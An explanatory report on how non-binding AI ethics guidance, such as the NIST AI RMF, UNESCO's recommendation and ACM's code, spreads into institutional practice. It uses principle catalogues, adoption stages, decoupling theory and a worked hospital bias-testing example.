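# How Non-Binding AI Ethics Guidance Spreads into Institutional Practice

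## What counts as non-binding AI guidance, and what counts as adopting it?

Non-binding AI guidance consists of principles, codes, recommendations and frameworks for responsible AI development and use that carry no legal penalty of their own for ignoring them. Governments, professional societies, research bodies and standards agencies have published hundreds of these documents. These organisations hope for diffusion, the spread of an idea or practice from one person or organisation to others over time. For example, delegates in Paris might agree on a sentence about fairness that leads a hospital in Ohio to change how it checks its software some years later. To find out whether that happens, a researcher first has to define guidance and adoption, and adoption is much harder to define.

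### Four families of guidance

Intergovernmental principles are guidance that governments write together. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers subjects from data policy to health care. Each state applies it "on a voluntary basis" (UNESCO, 2022), by passing laws or by other means.

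A professional code lists the duties that a professional society sets for its members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners, rewrote its code in 2018. Members' duties now include avoiding discrimination and taking "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI (ACM, 2018).

The Research Data Alliance, an international community that works on data sharing, writes recommendations on how scientists should handle data and tools, and compares them to technical standards. According to its *What are Recommendations and Outputs?*, it endorses only those that somebody has already adopted. One of its groups deals with AI and data visitation (DV), which means sending an analysis or a model to where the data sit instead of copying or moving the data. Pahlevan-Ibrekic, Sokolchik and colleagues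 (2024) drafted advice for that group in *Guidance for Ethics Committees Reviewing AI and DV*, which is meant for the committees that review research proposals. A companion text, *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, covers consent from the people whose data the models use.

Risk management frameworks set out steps for finding and handling what could go wrong with a system. The best-known one for AI is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released in January 2023. It is voluntary and meant for any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI.

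The families of guidance borrow from one another. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted its code from ACM's, as AAAI acknowledges in the preamble. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. So wording, at least, spreads easily, and anyone can trace it by comparing two documents.

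### What the NIST framework contains

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework into four functions, with 19 categories and 72 subcategories. *Govern* concerns the whole organisation: its policies, staff training, inventory of AI systems, documented roles, and executive responsibility for decisions about risk. *Map* concerns one system at a time. Staff record what the system is for, who will use it and where, the limits of its knowledge, and whom it could hurt. This should give them enough information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

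*Measure* is the largest function, with 22 subcategories. Staff test the system for reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under *manage*, the organisation assigns money and staff to the risks it has found, decides whether the system should proceed, plans for incidents, and makes someone responsible for switching the system off if it doesn't work as intended.

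Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, presented the framework at its launch as a way for organisations that had committed to AI principles to "convert those principles into practice". Each organisation decides how far to do so. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation may choose the categories that suit its resources. The subcategories also have no thresholds. Under *measure*, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but how much bias is too much depends on a risk tolerance that the organisation sets for itself.

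That flexibility makes sense in a document for every sector and every size of firm, but it makes adoption hard to count. A company that has trained its staff and one that works through all 72 subcategories can both truthfully say they use the framework. ACM's code raises the same difficulty. Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2018 rewrite, described it in ACM's announcement as a basis for decisions and not an algorithm for making them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has used it that way.

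Guidance can also change after organisations adopt it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. One category under *govern* concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the revision will presumably remove material that some organisations have already copied into their policies.

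### What "non-binding" means, and how guidance gains force

The OECD's Decisions are legally binding on its member countries, but its Recommendations are not. The principles that NIST borrowed from are in one of these Recommendations, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The OECD describes its Recommendations as a "political commitment" and expects the countries that sign up to do their best to follow them.

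A document with no legal force can still be enforced within the organization that issued it. Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022, a member who broke the code could receive a letter of admonishment, be banned from conferences or publications, or be expelled. If the member contested the finding before the full Council, a sanction required the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. The procedures did not apply to programmers who had never joined ACM.

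Other organizations can attach consequences too. A hospital can write a bias test into its contract with a software vendor, and the vendor is then obliged to do the test. A funder can make ethics review a condition of a grant, and an accrediting body can refuse to accredit an institution that skips the review.

Legislators and regulators can refer to a voluntary framework in a way that gives following it legal consequences, a practice known as regulatory referencing. *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a mild case. In a 2016 blog post, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote that the core functions of NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework corresponded to lapses it had alleged in its enforcement actions. The post gave companies that ignored the framework a fair idea of what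 the agency might allege in future complaints. Some American states have gone further and written the NIST AI framework into statute.

### Six stages of adoption

Adoption comes in degrees. The scale used from here on has six:

1. Awareness: the people concerned know that the guidance exists.
2. Endorsement: the organisation accepts it formally or in public.
3. Written policy: the organisation turns it into an internal rule.
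4. Assigned responsibility and resources: a particular person has the job, along with the time and authority to do it.
5. Routine practice: staff do the thing as part of ordinary work.
6. Effect on outcomes: somebody is better or worse off.

Suppose a hospital buys software that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor trained the model on patients elsewhere. Two relevant NIST subcategories cover demonstrating performance in conditions similar to those where the organisation will use the system, and evaluating fairness and bias. Together they amount to advice to test the model for bias on the hospital's own patients, which is a form of local evaluation.

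The test is simple. An analyst runs the model on last year's records and counts, for each group of patients, how many of those who developed sepsis it flagged in time. If, in a made-up example, it flagged 120 of 150 white patients (80%) and 30 of 50 Black patients (60%), the hospital has a problem with how well the model detects sepsis in Black patients.

**Awareness** is almost invisible from outside an institution. The hospital's head of informatics may have attended a webinar on the NIST framework or forwarded a link. Researchers measure awareness with surveys, and the results depend on who responds, because the head of informatics may know the framework well while the nurses who act on the score have never heard of it.

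**Endorsement** leaves a public trace, such as a press release, a signed pledge or a line in the annual report. It is the easiest stage to study because researchers can collect these documents without asking permission, but the documents reveal little about conduct. UNESCO's text rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the agency's 193 member states include countries that use AI for such surveillance. A hospital that does no more than issue a press release has engaged in symbolic adoption, which means accepting the guidance without changing the work it covers.

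**Written policy.** The hospital's procedures manual now bars any predictive model from going live until the data team has tested it by age, sex and ethnicity. A researcher needs to read the exact wording, which may mean asking the hospital for it. "Staff should consider potential bias" commits nobody to anything. If the policy names a test, a deadline and a person who signs, an auditor could tell whether staff had broken it.

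**Assigned responsibility and resources.** Somebody has to run the test, so evidence of adoption includes a job description that assigns the task, hours in a budget, access to patient records and the authority to delay a launch. Budgets and organisation charts help, but interviews help more because only the staff know whether the person responsible can use that authority just before a launch.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They described pushing for fairness without institutional support, against product deadlines, in teams that management kept reorganising. The interviews cannot show what share of companies are in this state, but they explain how a company can publish principles and leave nobody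 able to apply them.

The evidence of routine practice is the test reports. The most telling check is to count how many models in the hospital's full inventory have a dated report on file, and to see what happened after a bad result. If the reports are there and the hospital acts on them, that is substantive adoption, meaning that routine work has changed to do what the guidance describes. A survey question such as "Do you test your AI for bias?" is weaker evidence, since a hospital that tested one model three years ago can answer "yes" just as one with a standing testing programme can.

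The Research Data Alliance used to ask adopters whether they were trying out a recommendation or using it every day. Two adopters report on their experience before its Council endorses a recommendation, and the questions on its older page, *RDA Outputs*, included the level of adoption, with "pilot" and "production" as examples. Its current questions, in *Recommendations and Supporting Outputs-related processes and submission guidelines*, cover why the adopters chose the recommendation, whether they had to modify it, how much time it took and whether they would do it again, but no longer separate a trial from everyday use.

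**Effect on outcomes.** Measuring an effect would require data on how quickly patients in each group got antibiotics and how many died, before and after the testing began, ideally alongside the same figures from hospitals that did not test. Testing helps patients only if the hospital acts on the results, perhaps by lowering the score that triggers an alert or by pressing the vendor to retrain the model.

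The hospital may not know whether to act on the gap. With 150 sepsis cases in one group and 50 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. A hospital half the size, with 75 and 25 cases and the same percentages, could not rule out that there was no gap. It could follow the advice exactly and learn almost nothing. Organisational researchers call this means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out a policy faithfully but it still does not achieve its purpose.

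Organisations do not have to go through the stages in order. A data scientist at the hospital may have tested models for bias for years without hearing of NIST. On the scale above, that hospital has reached routine practice but skipped awareness, so it has the practice without having adopted the guidance.

### Did practice change, why, and did it help?

Studies of guidance often merge three questions: whether practice changed, whether the guidance caused the change, and whether the change helped anyone.

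A researcher needs at least two measurements to show change. If 60% of hospitals report that they test for bias, that rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same since the guidance came out. Two surveys are better evidence, provided similar hospitals answered the same question in both.

Cause is where most of the trouble lies, because guidance rarely arrives alone. Several other things could lead the hospital to test its sepsis model:

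- Law already in force. If discrimination by race is illegal, the hospital's lawyers have a reason to want the test whatever NIST publishes.
- The vendor. If the software comes with a built-in page that breaks accuracy down by patient group, the hospital may "test for bias" because the page is there.
- Money. A rich hospital can afford data scientists, and it is also the kind of hospital that sends people to conferences where they hear about frameworks. Awareness and testing would then go together even if neither led to the other.
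- Public scandal. After a newspaper reports that a model misses Black patients, boards start asking questions.

Scandals make it especially hard to tell whether guidance led to practice, since they can produce both at the same time. Stanford HAI's brief attributes much of the growth of AI ethics in industry and universities to growing attention from Congress and to the backlash after scandals such as the harvesting of Facebook users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Companies published principles and hired ethics staff in the same years, but that doesn't show that the principles led to the hiring.

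The clearest way to separate the effect of guidance from other causes is to give the guidance to some people at random and withhold it from others, which is feasible for a professional code but much less so for a hospital system. Where that isn't possible, a researcher can compare similar institutions that did and did not receive the guidance, or check whether testing began before the guidance existed. If a hospital's policy contains distinctive phrases from the guidance, that is good evidence that somebody read it when writing the policy, but it doesn't show that anyone ran a test.

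Some rival explanations for a change in practice turn out to be routes by which guidance spreads. The vendor may have built its accuracy page because its engineers had read NIST's subcategory on fairness. In that case the guidance did change the hospital's practice, but indirectly, and a survey of hospitals would miss it. Guidance can also work through law. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, the philosophers Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) observe that organisations have adopted a "staggering number" of non-binding codes and that practice has seemingly not improved. They argue that binding rules are necessary, partly to motivate organisations and partly to settle what high-level principles mean. If they are right, voluntary guidance may achieve almost nothing without law behind it, but could matter a great deal as a source for the law itself. Their argument relies heavily on the claim that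 practice has "seemingly" not improved, however, and data on practice can check that claim.

Adopting guidance can also do more harm than good. Bias testing takes analysts away from other work and can delay a useful model by months. A hospital that finds a 20-point gap may drop the sepsis score and go back to relying on the judgement of its doctors and nurses, which nobody has tested for bias.

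## How far have AI ethics principles spread on paper?

The early stages of adoption produce the most documents, so researchers measured those first. To build a principle catalogue, they collect as many AI ethics documents as they can find and record which principles each one contains. The main catalogues came out between 2019 and 2023, and most of the documents in them were written before ChatGPT was released. They show that a handful of principles spread very fast among governments and companies in rich countries. It is much less clear that these organisations meant the same things by those principles.

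### Building a catalogue

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing AI ethics guidelines. There was no unified database of such documents when they designed their search, so they started with four web pages that collected links to them and found 27 that qualified. They then searched Google for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", from a logged-out browser and worked through the results up to the 200th, which added 28. The texts and reference lists of those documents led to another 17, and they found 12 more before they stopped looking on 23 April 2019.

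A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or a closely related concept, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. A House of Lords committee report and a paper on malicious uses of AI therefore qualified alongside Google's principles, but documents available only in Chinese or Spanish did not.

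One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, applying 3,457 tags, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 into 13 categories, then merged two categories into others, leaving 11.

The way the team sorted principles has a large effect on how much agreement they found, because broader categories cover more documents. They put explainability, disclosure and communication under "transparency", so a company that promises to tell customers when they are talking to a bot counts towards transparency, and so does a ministry that wants developers to publish their source code. "Justice and fairness" covers bias, diversity, access to AI and the right to challenge a decision. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) grouped 47 principles into eight themes, and a document can easily touch on a theme that holds half a dozen principles.

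### The common core

Five of Jobin and colleagues' 11 principles appear in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. No principle appears in all 84. Sustainability appears in 14, dignity in 13, and solidarity in six.

Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 22 major guidelines and found much the same core, as did Fjeld and colleagues in their review of 36 documents. The figures below for both reviews come from *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023).

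| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 68% | 94% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 77% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 77% | 97% |

All four principles are common in every review, but the percentages vary widely. For privacy, they range from 56% to 97%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the documents were chosen. Hagendorff and Fjeld's team each picked prominent guidelines, which tend to be thorough, whereas Jobin's team included whatever qualified in a wide search.

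Corrêa and colleagues then built the largest of these catalogues, with 200 documents from 37 countries. They sorted the contents into 17 principles. The top five were again transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, plus a group covering reliability, safety and trustworthiness, which appeared in 78% of the documents. Nearly two-thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, with 61 from 2018 alone.

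The catalogues overlap, so this is not an independent fourth confirmation of the same finding. Corrêa's team began with two existing collections, one of which was the inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decision-making. That inventory also includes many of Jobin's documents. Corrêa's coders started from a list of principles drawn from the earlier catalogues, which they later revised. Some of the agreement between catalogues therefore comes from researchers reading the same documents with similar categories in mind. Corrêa and colleagues released their dataset, so others can recode it with different categories.

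### How many have any enforcement behind them

AlgorithmWatch examined whether the body that issued a document could act against those who ignored it. In 2019 it reviewed 21 voluntary commitments, quality seals and similar schemes, and *Ethical AI guidelines* reported that only three mentioned any oversight or quality control. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 documents, or about 6%.

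AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) set a low bar for calling a company's guidelines a "binding agreement". They could count if staff or outsiders could take a violation to an ethics board with at least the power to question the company's decision. AlgorithmWatch labels eight of the 167 entries in the archived list binding. One is Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google dissolved in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. Another is the Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making.

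These counts probably understate enforcement somewhat. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that the other 18 schemes in its 2019 review might have had undisclosed oversight. A company could also discipline an engineer under an ordinary employment contract without mentioning this in its AI principles, and the inventory deliberately excludes legislation. Even so, Corrêa and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. In their sample, 98% of documents proposed guidance with no legal force, and only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could do both). 2% came with practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or code for reducing bias.

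### Who writes them

In Jobin and colleagues' catalogue, the United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 of the 84 documents, and no document comes from an African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues looked for a wider range but still found 58 from the United States, seven from Latin America and one from Africa.

Some of this reflects the limits of the search. Corrêa's team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and it doubts that the 11 Chinese documents and one Indian document reflect how much thought those countries give to the subject. It also points out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection or privacy laws. A country that goes straight to legislation won't appear in a catalogue of guidelines.

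The imbalance is probably real all the same, and it appears in specialist fields. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (2024) analysed eight guidelines on AI in health care. Two came from intergovernmental organisations and the other six from high-income countries.

Guidelines from rich countries also spread abroad. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) examined Chinese academic papers on AI ethics, 110 of which referred to a guideline. Forty cited the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and 21 cited the Chinese government's own governance principles. Thirty-seven cited Isaac Asimov's science-fiction Three Laws of Robotics, so a citation is weak evidence that anyone is applying the text.

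### The same word with different meanings

Agreement among guidelines weakens when researchers compare how they define each principle. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of fairness. The Internet Society, an American non-profit, defines it as AI that "provides socio-economic opportunities for all", while New Zealand's AI Forum defines it as AI systems that "do not unjustly harm". Hospitals following either definition would count as endorsing fairness, but one following the New Zealand definition would have reason to check whether its sepsis model misses more cases among Black patients, while one following the Internet Society might instead ask whether poorer clinics can afford the software.

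The documents differ even more on privacy. Corrêa and colleagues describe a contrast that Fjeld's team drew between two 2018 documents. A Chinese white paper on AI standards accepted that AI might obtain information about people beyond what they had consented to share, while an Indian strategy paper argued that the public must become far more aware of the issue to give meaningful consent.

Accountability is the hardest core principle to define. Jobin and colleagues found that few documents define it, and that those that assign it differ on whether it falls to developers, designers, institutions or whole industries. Most organisations want a human to answer for what a system does, but Sage, a British software company, extended accountability to the algorithms.

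Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits to improve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination, a legal term in many countries, than about fairness and bias.

The principles can also conflict. Developers who want to reduce bias need larger and more varied datasets, but people who control their own data may refuse to share it. Jobin and colleagues found no clarity on which principle should take priority in such cases.

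### What researchers counted in 2025 and 2026

AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions to its inventory in April 2024 because it had no dedicated funding for it and crowdsourcing had failed. The newer counts cover only a single company, a single sector or a few international bodies.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of 424 web articles, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related form. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. Word counts don't measure how well the company behaves, and someone can discuss harm to users at length without calling it ethics. OpenAI's Charter is in Jobin's catalogue of 84 documents, but the counts suggest that anyone who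 now repeated that team's search for "ethical AI" could miss much of what leading developers write about the same concerns.

In health care, researchers have graded documents as well as counted them. For *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) searched eight academic databases, institutional websites and reference lists for frameworks that set out who should do what when a health system uses AI. The databases returned 10,175 records, of which the team kept 11 after removing duplicates and reading 163 documents in full. Websites and reference lists supplied another eight.

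The 19 frameworks have a lot in common. Seventeen contain ethical principles or values, and 18 tell health systems to validate or evaluate their AI tools. Fourteen stress the importance of identifying the need a tool should meet, but none offers a method for doing it.

The team graded each framework from 1 to 7 on five items adapted from AGREE-HS, an existing tool for appraising health systems guidance: the clarity of the problem, the range of people involved, the rigour of the methods, the quality of the recommendations, and implementability. Implementability covers what the framework's text contains on feasibility, barriers and things that help, the resources required, whether the work can continue over time, and whether it would transfer to other places. A score of 1 means the text has no relevant information, covers the item very poorly, or includes a statement by its authors that they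 did not do the work.

Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less on implementability, and eight of those scored 1. The two exceptions, by Liao and colleagues (score 6) and Daye and colleagues (score 4), were both written for individual organisations. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance had the best overall result in the review, 77%, but scored 2 on implementability. It scored 7, 7, 6 and 6 on the other items, for a total of 28 out of 35. Since the lowest possible total is 5, this converts to (28 − 5) / (35 − 5) = 77%.

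For the hospital with the sepsis model, the low scores mean that nearly every framework would recommend an evaluation, but hardly any would help it work out the cost, the staff hours or what usually goes wrong. This weakness could explain why a well-meaning hospital might stop at a written policy.

The score does not measure whether anybody has implemented a framework, however. Bedoya and colleagues set out a quite concrete procedure that sorts algorithms by risk, from review by a full committee down to no further review, yet their framework scored 2. It's also a little harsh to mark down the World Health Organization for not covering resources as a single hospital could, because its guidance has to serve countries with very different budgets. The grades also involve judgement, so the two raters scored separately and then agreed on a final figure.

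The count of 19 by Alami's team depends heavily on the inclusion rules. The team accepted only documents explicitly presented as AI governance for health systems, and excluded viewpoints, commentaries and conference proceedings. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a review whose search ran to March 2025, found 77 frameworks for acute care alone.

### From shared wording to shared practice

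Agreement on paper does not show that organisations behave alike. On the six-stage scale, a catalogue can show endorsement at most, and often it doesn't show even that. Only 24 of Jobin's 84 documents address the issuer's own members, staff or similar people within its sphere. Many of the others advise somebody else, and 13 do not specify an audience. A think tank's report calling on companies to be transparent adds a document to the catalogue even if no company has accepted the principle.

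Catalogues also can't show what share of organisations have adopted principles. Jobin and colleagues found 19 documents from private companies, but calculating an adoption rate would require knowing how many companies had AI systems and published nothing. Catalogues miss organisations that test their models carefully but never write principles.

Similar wording may also come from copying. If 30 organisations paraphrase the OECD's principles, a catalogue will record 30 endorsements of transparency, although only one group decided what to include. Such copying is still diffusion, but it is poor evidence that the organisations reached the same view independently. An organisation may copy for reasons that have little to do with its own AI systems, such as wanting to look like its peers.

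Hagendorff asked whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answered "No, most often not". Neither reading 22 guidelines nor counting 200 is enough to show whether that is true, because evidence about decisions has to come from watching people make them.

The best argument for taking the catalogues seriously is that common wording can contribute to later standards and laws, even if it changes little at first. AlgorithmWatch, whose staff are among the harshest critics of unenforced guidelines, similarly argues that guidelines influence research projects and expectations. For example, it says that companies and institutions now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce AI systems. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the principles may soon become laws, and note that the number of AI-related bills in legislative records rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021.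 The order of events in Europe is consistent with this argument, since the European Commission's expert group published voluntary guidelines in 2019 and the binding AI Act followed in 2024.

This seems right about vocabulary, but law has also influenced the guidelines. Many guidelines tie privacy to compliance with existing law, and 43 of the Chinese papers that referred to guidelines cited the EU's data protection regulation, which is itself a law. Some of the core principles may have spread because legislators had already acted.

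Sharing the same terms also leaves legislators with most of the drafting still to do. Only 111 of Corrêa's 200 documents define the technology they cover, which is the first thing a statute has to do. Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayır (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, compared reports from UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe. Two researchers coded the texts separately and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect). All five reports emphasised transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness. But UNESCO relied on education and capacity building, the OECD on flexible coordination among its members, the two EU institutions on binding regulation, and the Council of Europe on human rights law. A legislator who took the word "transparency" from any of them would still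 have to decide who must disclose what, to whom, and what happens if they don't.

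## Why might an organisation adopt guidance in name only?

A hospital can announce in an afternoon that it follows guidance on AI, but testing every model on its own patients takes staff time every year. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations announce policies they don't carry out, mostly in places with no AI, and their explanations rarely require anyone to lie.

### Why statements spread faster than practices

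The American sociologist Everett Rogers wrote the standard account of how new practices spread, *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He describes how people hear about an innovation, form a view of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and then look for signs that they chose well. The number of adopters over time usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few adventurous people start, adoption speeds up as others copy people they know, and then it slows as the last sceptics adopt.

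An innovation spreads faster if it improves on current practice, fits what people already value, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and produces results that others can see. Hybrid maize, the textbook case, spread through Iowa in the 1930s partly because a farmer could sow one field with it and the neighbours could see the crop.

Bias testing does badly on almost all of Rogers's criteria. A hospital testing a sepsis model needs an analyst and at least a year of records, and it learns little from a trial on few patients. The benefit of a successful test is harm that doesn't happen, which Rogers thought was why preventive measures spread slowly. A page of AI principles does well on every criterion because it costs little, conflicts with nobody's values, and is visible to everyone on the day it is published. Rogers's theory therefore predicts that principles will spread faster than testing,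 which fits the surge in documents that Corrêa and colleagues found from 2018.

The theory explains delay better than pretence, though. Unlike a farmer who buys seed and never plants it, an organisation can gain a good deal from a policy it never uses.

### Looking like everyone else

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that the state and the professions now do more than competition to make organisations in the same field similar. They described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments and funders. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in similar ways and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

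*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had sharply cut the government funding that WNET relied on, so the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants, who recommended the same few organisational models to many clients, advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. WNET ended up resembling other broadcasters.

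Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures could all push the hospital towards the same AI policy. The pressure is coercive if a funder asks every applicant for a policy. It is mimetic if the hospital's managers, unsure what good AI governance looks like, copy the policy of a famous teaching hospital. It is normative if the head of informatics learned on a professional course that every hospital should have such a policy. AAAI's adaptation of ACM's code is a real example of copying between professional societies.

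DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike where goals are ambiguous and the technology is uncertain, and "fair AI" is an ambiguous goal for an uncertain technology. But their theory explains why organisations resemble each other, so it would predict the same policy in 50 hospitals whether or not the policy did any good. The text of the policy also wouldn't show which pressure to conform had produced it.

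### Policies as ceremony

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why a policy can be worth having even if nobody acts on it. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, posts, goals and written rules) from what its people do all day. Society comes to regard some parts of the formal structure as marks of a proper organisation. Having them brings an organisation legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they work, and lacking them makes it look negligent. Their examples include No Smoking signs, which protect a firm from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them, and economic analyses that reassure investors even if nobody reads them.

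Tying the work closely to formal rules causes trouble because the rules are general and often fit particular cases badly. Different outsiders also want incompatible things, and close inspection would put these problems on the record. An organisation could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that the rules don't fit, or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan thought each of these would lose it support. The easier course is decoupling, in which managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. For example, they write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients".

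Such an organisation holds together because people assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. Inspection violates that assumption, so managers avoid it, as do accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, who tend to accept credentials at face value.

An AI company that appoints a head of responsible AI could be adopting guidance in name only. Investors and journalists can see the post on the organisation chart, but nobody asks whether its holder has delayed any product launches. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the study behind Stanford HAI's brief, Ali and colleagues (2023) suggest that their interviewees may have lacked support because their role was designed to be symbolic.

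Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that ceremony creates as "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in their organisation often try hard behind the scenes to make things work. Nurses at the sepsis hospital might learn which alerts to distrust and check those patients themselves. This would protect patients but also hide the model's faults from anyone who could fix them.

The article illustrates its propositions, often with examples from schools, but does not test them. It also leaves open whether loose organisations serve society worse in the long run.

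### Two kinds of gap

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that researchers following Meyer and Rowan had concentrated on the wrong gap, policy-practice decoupling, where staff do not do what the policy requires. They thought means-ends decoupling, where staff follow the policy faithfully but it fails, had become more common and more consequential. Demands for transparency have made it dangerous to have an unused policy, because outsiders now treat it as a moral failure. Organisations respond by carrying out their policies, including those with no clear connection to the intended result.

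A hospital has a policy-practice gap if its manual requires a bias test but it has no test reports on file. Algorithm audits can be an example of a means-ends gap. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors reported making recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. In those cases the audit took place as promised, but at least part of the problem remained.

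Bromley and Powell expected means-ends gaps where results are hard to measure, where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and where the outside world makes fragmented demands. For these reasons, Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely place for such gaps. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor work with such unclear results grow more complicated, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. For example, a company might add a review form, then a committee to read the forms, then a new process to replace the committee, without learning whether any of these steps made its products safer.

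An inspector who only asks for test reports can catch a hospital that never tests, but will pass one whose tests are too small to detect anything.

### When changing the work pays

A simple model, made up here as an illustration, shows why a calculating organisation might stop at the announcement. Suppose a hospital has already announced that it follows guidance on bias testing. It can now change its work or do nothing more. Four quantities matter:

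- B is what the hospital itself gains from the changed work, such as fewer missed cases and fewer complaints.
- C is the extra cost of changing the work.
- p is the chance that somebody finds out the adoption was empty.
- L is the loss to the hospital if they do.

The hospital also gains something from the announcement, A, but it gets A either way. If it changes the work, its payoff is A + B − C. If it does nothing, its payoff is A − pL. A appears on both sides and cancels, so changing the work pays when

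B + pL > C.

Suppose that, in thousands of dollars a year, B = 50, C = 200, p = 0.1 and L = 500. The expected loss from exposure is 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the left side is 100 and the right side is 200. Symbolic adoption therefore leaves the hospital better off by an expected $100,000 a year, although it would lose $500,000 if exposed. Three interventions reverse the result.

| Case | B | p | L | C | B + pL | What pays |
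|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 200 | 100 | Symbolic adoption |
| Mentoring cuts the cost | 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 90 | 100 | Changing the work |
| A funder checks | 50 | 0.4 | 500 | 200 | 250 | Changing the work |
| A legal defence rewards real compliance | 170 | 0.1 | 500 | 200 | 220 | Changing the work |

Mentoring works because an experienced hospital can share its scripts and what it learned from its mistakes, so the newcomer doesn't have to work everything out alone. The funder doesn't have to catch everyone, since any p above 0.3 is enough with these numbers. The legal defence adds 120 to B only because it is limited to hospitals that do the tests. If a court accepted a written policy as proof, a hospital with an empty policy would gain the same 120, and the defence would no longer give hospitals a reason to test. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that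 American courts have often accepted such symbolic compliance in employment law.

Interventions that are too weak alone can work together. Raising p to 0.2 increases the left side to 150, which is still less than 200. Cutting C to 140 without changing p also fails, because the left side is only 100. With both changes, the left side is 150, which exceeds the new C of 140.

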